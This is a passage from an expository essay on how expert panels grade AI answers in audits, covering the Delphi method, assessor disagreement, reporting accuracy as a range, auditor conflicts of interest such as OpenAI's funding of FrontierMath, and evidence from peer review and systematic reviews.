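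The Delphi method depends on graders reading one another's reasons and judging them on their merits. Some may instead look at the count and join the larger group, even though responses are anonymous. Others drop out, and if the dissenters leave first, agreement will rise although nobody has changed their mind. The threshold for consensus is also a choice, so 75% in favour can be enough under one protocol but not another. Several rounds on hundreds of answers would take weeks, so an auditor might use Delphi only for writing the rubric and for the most important disagreements.

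The rounds can still help diagnose why graders disagree. A grader who made a slip will probably correct it after the first summary. If the graders ask for the same missing fact, the question needs rewriting. If they understand the opposing reasons and still hold their original verdicts two rounds later, their disagreement is probably real, and the auditor should report it as such.

### Giving one lawyer the last word

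*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes the role of the topic authority, the senior lawyer who decided appeals. Each of the seven requests for documents had one topic authority, who decided what the request covered. Each team could consult that lawyer for up to ten hours, and the reviewers worked from written guidelines based largely on the lawyer's advice. Teams gave written grounds for their appeals, and the topic authority's ruling was final.

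The TREC Legal Track had one lawyer decide what each request meant, and teams could ask that lawyer how to interpret it. This copies real litigation, where a senior lawyer has to certify to the court that the client's response is complete and correct. For 20 of the 24 sets of results, however, teams used less than half of the time available with the lawyer, and the lawyers remarked on the lack of contact in reflections published by the track.

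A final ruling can still be wrong. Grossman had been the topic authority for the request about destroying documents. Cormack reviewed about 100 of her rulings, disagreed with one and found nine arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing her earlier decisions. She contradicted herself on three, called two arguable and confirmed five. These were the hardest cases in the sample, so she was surely more consistent overall, but a single authority's rulings still need checking. The appeals also depended on the teams, so if a reviewer and all the teams made the same mistake about a document, nobody had a reason to contest it.

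An AI audit can use a topic authority when someone has the authority to settle the question. A hospital could ask its chief pharmacist to rule on answers about its own prescribing policy. Nobody has that authority over the motives of a police battalion, and a higher court can overrule a judge's view of an unsettled legal point. The audit report should name the authority and publish the guidelines, so readers know whose interpretation the score reflects.

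### Why rankings can survive disagreement

Disagreement matters less when the auditor only wants to know which system is better. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this on search systems at TREC. For each of 48 topics, three people independently judged which documents were relevant. Two assessors usually agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Voorhees then ranked the systems many times, using different combinations of the assessors' judgements.

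The rankings hardly changed. NIST reports an average Kendall correlation of 0.938 between them. If there are no ties, this means that, on average, about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order from one ranking to another.

Assessors can disagree about scores but agree on which system is better, because a strict assessor tends to lower every system's score. One assessor might give two systems 80% and 70%, and a stricter one 65% and 56%. Both rank the first system higher, but their scores for it differ by 15 points. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that absolute scores change with the assessor and that only comparisons are meaningful. The NYU Langone physicians likewise disagreed about individual answers but not about which kind of tool was better.

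Comparisons between systems are reliable only if the assessors' habits affect all the systems about equally. Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer test with 43 topics, using new judgements from eight academics. The new ranking still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the original, but scores generally fell, and some systems built on large language models dropped in the ranking. Developers had used the original judgements for years to choose and refine their systems, and Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems had come to fit one set of assessors' opinions. They also scored the academics' averaged judgements as if they were a search system's results. The score was about 0.81 out of 1, so a system that scores much higher may be matching the original assessors' preferences rather than searching better.

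In an audit of medical answers, graders who all like long answers could favor a system that writes longer ones, and their bias won't cancel out. Two systems with nearly equal scores can also swap places when the graders change, even if the overall ranking is stable.

### Reporting accuracy as a range

An auditor who needs an absolute figure can make the result reflect the experts' disagreement. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* for AI systems that identify skin conditions from images. Several dermatologists had each given a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they saw. Evaluators usually merge such lists into one "correct" condition and mark the system against it.

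Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate how probable each condition was and how uncertain those probabilities were. They drew many plausible sets of probabilities, scored the system against each set, and averaged the results. The spread of the scores shows how much the uncertainty in the reference answers affects the system's score. If eczema is the most likely condition in 70% of the draws for an image, a system that answers "eczema" gets an average of 70% credit for that image instead of full credit.

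A large share of the images had very uncertain reference answers. The usual method considerably overstated the systems' performance, and measures such as accuracy could shift by several percentage points. But the probabilities describe what dermatologists believe, so a method that uses them can't detect a mistake that all the dermatologists share.

Most audits can manage something simpler. Take 200 answers, of which the graders unanimously call 140 right and 30 wrong, and split on the other 30:

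- If all the split answers are wrong, accuracy is 140/200, or 70%.
- If all the split answers are right, accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.

Suppose experts agree that 140 of a system's 200 answers are right and 30 are wrong, but disagree about the other 30. The auditor should report that accuracy lies between 70% and 85%. A majority vote might pass 20 of the disputed answers and produce a figure of 80%, which looks precise but depends on close votes. A hospital that requires 65% accuracy can accept the system however the disputed answers are resolved, but one that requires 80% can't yet tell whether the system meets its standard. If a wrong answer could kill a patient, that hospital should plan for 70%.

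Investigating the disagreements can narrow the range of possible accuracy scores. Suppose 18 of the 30 disagreements came from slips or missing information, and on a second look the experts judge 12 of those answers right and six wrong. Then 152 answers are right, 36 are wrong and 12 remain in dispute, so accuracy is between 76% and 82%. The auditor should publish the 12 disputed answers with each side's reasons, so that readers who agree with one side can calculate the score on that view.

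This range reflects only the disagreement among graders. The 200 questions are a sample, and adding the usual 95% margins of error to both ends of the original range widens it to roughly 64% to 90%. Even the wider range doesn't account for answers that every grader got wrong.

The share of answers on which graders split depends partly on the size of the panel. If each grader has a 5% chance of misgrading an easy answer, two graders will split on about 10% of them, and ten graders on about 40%. A bigger panel could therefore make the same system look more controversial. Before grading starts, the auditor should decide how many graders will see each answer and how many must dissent for it to count as split.

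## Conflicts of interest among auditors

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or intellectual stake that could bias an auditor's judgement. Voting, discussion and adjudication all rely on graders wanting to get the answer right, but a grader who owns shares in the developer, or whose firm hopes for another contract, also has a reason to prefer a particular verdict and may lean towards it without noticing. A conflict doesn't prove bias, so it helps to look at studies that have measured how much such stakes affect judgement.

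### Where the conflicts come from

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The developer may also control what the public hears about the audit. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that managed the release of a consultant's audit results.

Other auditors have products of their own. Alibaba, whose team corrected Humanity's Last Exam, makes models that are tested on it. Scale AI, which helped build the exam, also sells training data to AI developers. A company in that position could sell data that resembles its own test, and low scores on the test help advertise that data. In the medical dispute, OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU researchers wanted to build a competing product.

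An auditor may also depend on a company for access to its models. Evaluators who test models before release could lose that access after a harsh report, and a funding disclosure wouldn't reveal this pressure because the company hasn't paid them.

Intellectual commitments, such as a historian's loyalty to one explanation of a revolt, are harder to list on a form. A doctor who helped write a guideline may be slow to accept that it doesn't fit a patient. People with such commitments are often among the best informed, so excluding them means losing expertise.

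### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

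Gujarat already required audit teams to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
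- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This covered the cost of the work and didn't depend on what they reported.
- **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

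Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

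Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. A lack of skill therefore can't explain the false reports, and stricter qualifications probably wouldn't have prevented them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a bribe, and re-checks do little if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus improved reporting further. The central fund held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether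 the audited industry would pay into such a fund.

An AI audit could copy most of this, but a bonus for matching a second grader would reward guessing the prevailing opinion. Two competent psychiatrists may grade the same reply very differently, whereas two competent technicians who measure the same waste water should get similar readings. It would be safer to base any bonus on finding planted errors and on questions with a firm reference answer.

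### Who pays for drug studies

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, though sponsors were not assigned to studies at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

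Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to spend money on products that already look promising. But Lundh and colleagues found that standard risk-of-bias checks, which look at how researchers ran a study, could not explain the gap. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers measured this.

A sponsor can influence a study before anyone collects data. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), the possible routes include how the researchers frame the question and design the study. A trial that compares a new drug with a weak alternative can follow every rule and still make the drug look better than it is. In an AI audit, a vendor could gain a similar advantage by supplying the questions or choosing which version of a competitor's system to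 include. An auditor therefore needs to know who designed the test, even if the method appears sound.

### When the best-informed reviewers are also biased

Committees of scientists score research grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Their members may favour work like their own, but they also understand it best. Li (2017) tried to measure both effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method, which used almost 100,000 applications. Li treated a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

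Good scientists attract more citations, so connected applicants might succeed because they are better. Permanent committee members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, although the two groups have similar scientific records. To account for differences in applicants' quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of connected reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. If these applicants are equally good on average, any difference in their success should come from the permanent members' extra influence.

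Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Scientists often apply for these grants with research that is nearly finished, and publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched application titles to papers that the applicants published soon after the meeting, before a grant could have made much difference, and counted those papers' citations.

Better information should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, while favouritism should help both. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of strong and weak applications:

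| | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| No connected reviewer | 30% | 20% |
| Connected reviewer with better information only | 38% | 12% |
| Connected reviewer with favouritism only | 35% | 25% |
| Connected reviewer with both | 43% | 17% |

When connected reviewers bring both favouritism and better information, the favouritism raises the overall success rate from 25% to 30%, and the better information widens the gap between strong and weak applications from 10 points to 26. Strong applications make up 72% of the winners instead of 60%, so this committee chooses better despite its bias. But the budget is fixed, so the extra grants leave fewer for applicants without a connected reviewer. Whether the committee should exclude connected reviewers depends on which effect is larger.

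In the draft of Li's NIH study, each additional permanent committee member connected to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, holding the total number of connected reviewers constant. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. But the committees were also better at identifying strong applications from connected applicants than from others. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate that excluding closely connected reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

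That is a small net benefit, and Li claims only, in the published abstract, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because members of a close-knit field may cite one another generously.

Reviewers don't always favour their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose knowledge was closer to the applicant's gave harsher evaluations. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, so some of their favouritism may have been towards people rather than topics. If so, hiding which system wrote an answer should also help in an AI audit, though a grader with a favourite theory will still recognise that theory in an answer.

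Li's result is a reason to keep a historian with strong views on the panel, because those views come with knowledge of the subject. It does little to justify including an auditor who owns shares in the developer, since owning shares brings no such knowledge. A former employee of the developer is a harder case, because they may know where the system tends to fail. They could suggest questions to the panel without grading the answers.

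### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the non-profit research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and an updated version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then drew attention to the undisclosed funding and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

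Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. In reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the lack of transparency was a mistake and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

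Several people replied that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raised the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" without its own test on held-out problems.

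The economist Paul Romer also objected, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, that OpenAI would still see the held-out problems, even without the solutions. A company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its models on similar topics.

Epoch later went further with Tier 4, its hardest set, withholding both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48. Outsiders can check the Tier 4 results for signs that access helped. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro.

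| Model and set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-out problems. Epoch says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the Tier 1–3 problems and Epoch held out only 53, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no advantage to one of more than 20 points.

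The held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the others. If models from rival companies, which had access to neither set, have the same gap in their scores, the two sets probably differ in difficulty. Access is the more likely explanation if the gap appears only in the scores of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The same page reports that Epoch released a second version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Cutting all ties to OpenAI would not have fixed those errors.

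Epoch AI alone owns its newer benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* explains that anyone can buy access to the programs that check proposed solutions, though OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. So Epoch still earned money from a company it tests. The conflict matters less here because nobody has a solution for a model to memorise, and mathematicians confirm any solution that the programs accept.

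Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations, including a grant of more than $22 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for the companies' contracts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on those companies.

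### Laboratories that test their own models

OpenAI created HealthBench, and its own models have ranked among the best on it. A laboratory that designs a test chooses the questions, the points each criterion is worth and the model that does the grading, and any of these choices may favor its own models. This can happen even if its staff don't intend it, because a model will tend to do well on a test if they built both with the same idea of a good answer.

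But HealthBench is public, so others can examine the rubrics and change the grader, as the NYU team did. FrontierMath's problems are secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. A laboratory that publishes a benchmark could reduce both the risk of contamination and the need for trust by giving an outside body a private set of similar questions and letting it run the official tests.

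Companies also grade their own models on tests that other people wrote. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that xAI graded its model's answers to the USAMO, a proof-based American mathematics competition, "without much transparency", and that this is common practice. Proofs earn partial credit, so a lenient grader can raise the score considerably.

A company that tests its own model chooses the test conditions, even when the marking is automatic. OpenAI ran its own FrontierMath tests of o3 without Epoch AI. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of the problems. Customers using the ordinary product may not get the advertised performance, even though none of these choices is dishonest.

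### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | Evidence | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A laboratory experiment, in which it made advice worse | The conflict itself |
| Recusal of connected experts | Li's estimate of a small loss of quality at the NIH | Biases that the whole field shares |
| A limit on conflicted members | Apparently no experiment | The influence of those who remain |
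| Central payment, random assignment and re-checks | A randomised trial in Gujarat, as a package | Intellectual commitments, and bias in the test's design |

Disclosure takes little effort, and without it nobody could have questioned OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. But it can backfire. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The task was very different from a professional audit, but a hospital administrator who reads that a vendor paid the graders has the same difficulty knowing how much to discount their findings.

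**Recusal** works best when a conflict affects only a few answers. Cochrane doesn't let a trial's author judge the trial's quality or decide whether a review should include it, though the author may still work on the rest of the review. An audit panel could likewise stop a grader from judging answers about a guideline they helped to write. If every available expert on a rare disease has worked on the same guideline, the panel may have to let one of them grade those answers and explain why.

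**Limits on conflicted members** allow a panel to include some people with conflicts of interest, since it may need them. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine recommended that members with conflicts should be a minority of a guideline panel, that the chair should have none, and that funders should have no role in developing the guideline. Cochrane tightened its policy in 2020 and now requires at least 66% of a review's authors, including the first and last, to be free of relevant conflicts. On a team of nine, the Institute of Medicine's rule would allow four conflicted members and Cochrane's would allow three.

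These rules suit panels that decide everything together, but in an AI audit a few graders usually judge each answer. If the auditor picks three of the nine panel members at random for each answer and goes by the majority, conflicted graders would be the majority on about 23% of the answers if the panel has three of them, and on about 40% if it has four. The auditor should therefore apply the limit to each answer's graders as well as to the whole panel, for example by allowing at most one conflicted grader out of three.

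**Central payment and random assignment** require an organisation to collect the money and choose the auditors, such as the clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would need enough auditors in each specialty for random assignment to protect their independence. If only two firms can assess answers about paediatric cancer, a developer can easily stay on good terms with both.

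Existing institutions can recheck an audit. For example, a hospital that receives a vendor's audit of 200 answers could have its own specialists regrade a random 40 without seeing the original verdicts. If the vendor's auditor wrongly passed 20 of the 200, there is a better than 98% chance that the 40 will include at least one of them. The specialists could still miss the error, and a single disagreement may be an honest difference of judgment. But if they disagree with several verdicts, and all of those verdicts favoured the vendor, the hospital would have good reason to have the other 160 answers regraded.

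## What peer review and systematic reviews teach about panels

In peer review, a journal normally asks a few researchers in the same field to judge a paper before publishing it. In a systematic review, a team gathers all the studies on a question and appraises them by rules it wrote beforehand. Both methods rely on experts judging other people's work, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than they have tested AI audits.

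### How often journal reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average rating of two such reviewers has a reliability of only about 0.51, and reaching 0.80 would take eight reviewers.

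Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, and so did studies that described the rating scale reviewers had used. Bornmann and colleagues therefore find reports of high agreement less credible than reports of low agreement. A small study can find high agreement by chance, and its authors may be more eager to publish a high figure than a low one. A hospital should be equally careful when a vendor reports excellent agreement among three graders on 30 answers.

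Some researchers think these figures are too pessimistic. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used a different version of kappa and found that reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but not about which to reject. The weaker agreement on rejections matters more for an accuracy audit, because the answers graders should fail are the ones that could hurt someone.

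Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They looked at reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors. Several were linked to agreement, but most of the effects were small. An auditor who wants steadier verdicts will probably gain more by adding graders than by choosing graders whose backgrounds suggest they will agree.

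### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, secretly gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the larger 2021 experiment and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

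| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.34. If the conference had repeated the process with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the organisers recruited thousands of extra reviewers, but decisions did not become noticeably less consistent.

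Some of the disagreement in 2021 may come from the experiment itself. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which could have pushed the two decisions further apart.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the leaders said that the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw.

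An AI auditor could copy the NeurIPS experiment by giving a random tenth of the answers to a second panel that knows nothing about the first. Comparing the two panels' decisions tests the whole procedure, including the discussion and the chair's influence on it, whereas ordinary measures of agreement compare graders before they talk to each other. The comparison can also expose false confidence, as it did for 24 NeurIPS papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

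The two committees were especially unlikely to agree on rare problems. One flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If graders in an audit are looking for the few answers that could kill a patient, the auditor should investigate every flag, including those that only one grader raised.

To find where the disagreement in the 2014 data came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in about 6,000 scores into the quality that reviewers saw in common (1.28), each reviewer's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper (1.27). Correcting for harshness or generosity would therefore remove only about 9% of the variation, and individual opinion makes up half of the rest.

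Conference reviewers disagree partly as a matter of taste, since they judge whether a paper is original and important as well as whether it is correct. An accuracy auditor doesn't need to judge whether an answer is exciting, so graders should be able to agree more than conference reviewers do, and the physicians who graded German exam questions did agree more.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Citations measure influence rather than correctness, so this is only indirect evidence about AI audits, but it suggests that a panel's judgment is more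 reliable when it rejects a bad system than when it ranks two good ones.

They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If reviewers must make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a shared prejudice would count against the same kind of paper every time. A panel recruited from one hospital could likewise mark down a system for following another country's guidelines.

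### Looking for planted errors

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, and had 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, read them. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Disagreements about importance can't explain these results.

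The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Many reviewers who reached the right verdict therefore missed one of the best reasons for it. An auditor should ask graders to mark the error they found, since a "fail" without an explanation may be based on something trivial.

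Some of the reviewers had received face-to-face training or a self-taught course before the second paper. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7, in a comparison of 418 people. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes changes to scientific publishing, this small benefit was no longer apparent in the trial's follow-up after six months. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so some of them may just have become stricter.

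Adding a second reviewer would probably help more than training the first. An untrained reviewer who finds 2.7 of nine errors has a 30% chance of catching a typical one. Training raises that to 36%. If two untrained reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everybody, but a second reviewer would still help more than training unless it fell below 36%.

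A respected journal already considered these reviewers qualified. *Peer Review*, an overview of the subject, cites a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Because the evidence on backgrounds is mixed, an auditor can't safely stop checking graders once they have passed a screening test. Planting a few errors in each week's batch would show whether graders are still paying attention in the fourth week.

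### Reviewers whom the authors suggest

Many journals invite authors to suggest reviewers. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal accepted 67% of manuscripts when editors had chosen all the reviewers, 79% when authors had suggested some of them, and 89% when authors had suggested all of them.

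Better papers might have attracted more of the reviewers suggested by authors, so Acuna and colleagues compared suggested reviewers with other reviewers of the same manuscript. The suggested reviewers were still more favourable, by about a fifth of the step from "major revision" to "minor revision". That is roughly 60% of the gap across all manuscripts, so differences between papers probably explain only part of it.

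Nobody can tell from these data which reviewers were right, since the reviewers chosen by editors may have been too harsh. Either way, authors who picked their own reviewers improved their chances. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports the same tendency at three other journals. At two of them, the final decisions followed the other reviewers' recommendations more closely, perhaps because editors had learned to discount praise from an author's nominee. An auditor who just averages the grades does not correct for this kind of bias.

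Authors could also name reviewers they did not want. Editors rarely used those reviewers, but on the 42 manuscripts that allowed a comparison, the unwanted reviewers gave much lower scores than the editors' choices. A developer could therefore gain from vetoing graders as well as from nominating them. It may have a good reason to object, such as a grader's job at a competitor. The auditor can hear the reason, decide whether to exclude the grader, and list any nominations and objections in the audit report.

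### Adding a statistician

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of whether a panel of clinicians benefits from a methodologist. A Spanish medical journal sent every paper in the trial to two clinical reviewers. Some papers, chosen at random, also went to a statistical reviewer. Independently of that, the reviewers of some papers received a letter suggesting that they use a checklist.

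Two evaluators scored each paper on submission and again after revision, using a 36-item scale that ran from 36 to 180 points. They didn't know which papers a statistician had reviewed or which had received the checklist letter. In the 115 papers analysed, review by a statistician added 5.5 points to the improvement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Papers without a statistician improved by fewer than 5 points, so adding one roughly doubled the benefit of peer review. The checklist letter added 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

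The largest gains were in quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design, which suggests that the statisticians' training mattered. Having a third reviewer of any kind might also have helped, since the papers with a statistician had three reviewers instead of two. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with another by the same team and estimates the improvement at 0.58 standard deviations. Both trials took place at the same journal, so the benefit could be smaller at a journal whose clinical reviewers know more statistics.

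A statistician who reviews a finished paper can ask the authors to describe a poor sample honestly but can't replace it. An auditor should therefore bring in a statistician before choosing the sample of questions.

Checklists can still be useful, even though the checklist letter failed. The journal never asked reviewers whether they had used one. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a tool that took trained junior researchers through the required items of a trial report. They spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. If an auditor wants graders to check for fabricated citations, the grading form should include a required question about them for every answer graded.

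### How a systematic review divides the work

A systematic review splits a large judgement into smaller ones and has more than one person make each of them:

1. The team writes a protocol and registers it publicly. The protocol sets out the question, the outcomes that matter and the planned analysis, so that nobody can quietly change them after seeing the results.
2. It states which studies it will include, for example randomised trials in adults that lasted at least 12 weeks.
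3. Two people read the search results separately and decide which studies qualify.
4. Two people separately copy the data from each study onto a form that the team has tried out beforehand.
5. If the two disagree and can't settle it by discussion, a third person decides.
6. The team judges how far flaws in each study could have distorted its results.
7. It combines the results and rates how certain the conclusion is.

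The evidence for having two people screen studies is fairly good. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. If two screeners erred independently and kept every study that either one chose, they would miss about 2%. The pairs came close to that, so most of the single screeners' misses were probably individual slips.

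Reviewers can make errors even when copying numbers out of a paper. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, describe a study that rechecked two trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the numbers for at least one of the two trials contained a noticeable error.

In another study they describe, having one person extract the data and a second check it led to about 22% more errors than having both extract it from scratch, but saved 49 minutes on average. The checker has already seen an answer and may be inclined to accept it. For the same reason, graders in an audit shouldn't see each other's verdicts until they have recorded their own.

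Experience made little difference to accuracy, as novices and veterans both made errors in about a quarter of the items. The errors seldom changed a review's conclusions, so Mathes and colleagues suggest saving double extraction for the data that matter most. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* makes double extraction mandatory for outcomes but only "highly desirable" for descriptions of the studies. An AI auditor could likewise have two people judge whether each answer is correct and safe, and one person record its length and date.

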